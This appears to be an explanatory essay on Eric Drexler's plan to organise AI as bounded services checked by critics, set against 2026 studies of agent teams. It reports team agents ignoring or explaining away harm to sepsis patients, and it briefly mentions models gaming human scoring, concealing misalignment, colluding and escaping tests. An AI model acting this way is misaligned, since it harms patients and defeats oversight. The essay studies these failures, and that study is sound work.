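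Drexler proposes organising AI much as people organise large projects. Several models propose competing plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and specialised systems carry out its parts with fixed budgets and limited authority while other systems monitor the results. He argues that collusion among the components would be difficult because many of them would be assigned to expose one another's mistakes, so the structure could be trustworthy even if some components were not. He concedes that models may exploit flaws in how people score them, or conceal their misalignment, but considers these engineering and governance problems that do not follow from capability itself.

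Drexler was right that systems with many components would become common. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) calls teams of agents the standard way to divide up work and run long projects. Many agents worked together on OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and programming tools now come with teams of agents that share a task list. But in earlier studies that the paper cites, a single agent often matched a team of copies of one model, and coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

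Drexler's critics were right about the components, many of which are copies of one general-purpose model and often work as agents for hours at a time. Whether such an agent still counts as a service depends on what is bounded. An agent with an afternoon to repair one program has a bounded task, but it has an enormous choice of means if it can run any command and reach the internet. The tests from which models escaped in the summer of 2026 presumably had a defined end, so a bounded task is not enough to contain a capable agent. Drexler also calls for limited authority and resources, which developers have to enforce separately.

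### Safety in teams of agents

Experiments have begun to test Drexler's claim that structure can make a system trustworthy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

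These goals were incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program treated nobody else. The budget covered only 14 treatments, so the experiment measured how the agents traded lives against money.

In the basic team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's program did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A company therefore can't judge how safe a team will be by testing one agent, or by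 testing the team on one task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Each agent may have acted sensibly, since an agent that goes beyond its assignment can also cause harm. But the restraint Drexler wants from each component can leave none of them responsible for the patients.

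Group chats and reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to make one coder responsible for meeting it, with permission to change any part. This supports Drexler's view that structure matters, because the same model behaved much more safely in a better-organised team. The results are less encouraging for his reliance on critics, but the reviewers were copies of the model they were reviewing and were cooperating with the coders, so the experiment did not test rival systems with different training. Srinivasan and colleagues also chose their two programming tasks because earlier work had found teams less safe on them, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

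Paliskara and colleagues studied a different division of labour, in which each agent served a different person and the agents had to share something, such as a budget or a calendar. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could communicate.

| Shared resource | Measure | Team | Coordinator | Team after changes |
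|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | Above the coordinator with four or eight users |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

These experiments mostly measured usefulness, but the clinic experiment comes close to a safety test. Some agents booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's team missed. So when the team failed, it was often because it didn't act on information it already had. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the team's results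 above the coordinator's. In the computing budget experiment, adding a team lead with instructions to maximise the value of the finished work had a similar effect, except in the largest teams. Teams could therefore divide the work and still succeed, but someone had to anticipate what would be left undone.

Agents built on one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which travellers all received the same warning. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, but none of the AI agents did. The researchers think the agents kept avoiding the quicker road because they were similar and shared the same warning, although the experiment did not isolate how much people's more varied habits helped them.

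Such similarity matters for Drexler's plan because he relies on independent checks. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 cases. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss it about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Drexler wrote in 2019 that diversity among AI systems was essential for this reason. A hospital that bought reviewers from three companies in 2026 to get this diversity would still have to find out whether all three had adapted the same underlying model.
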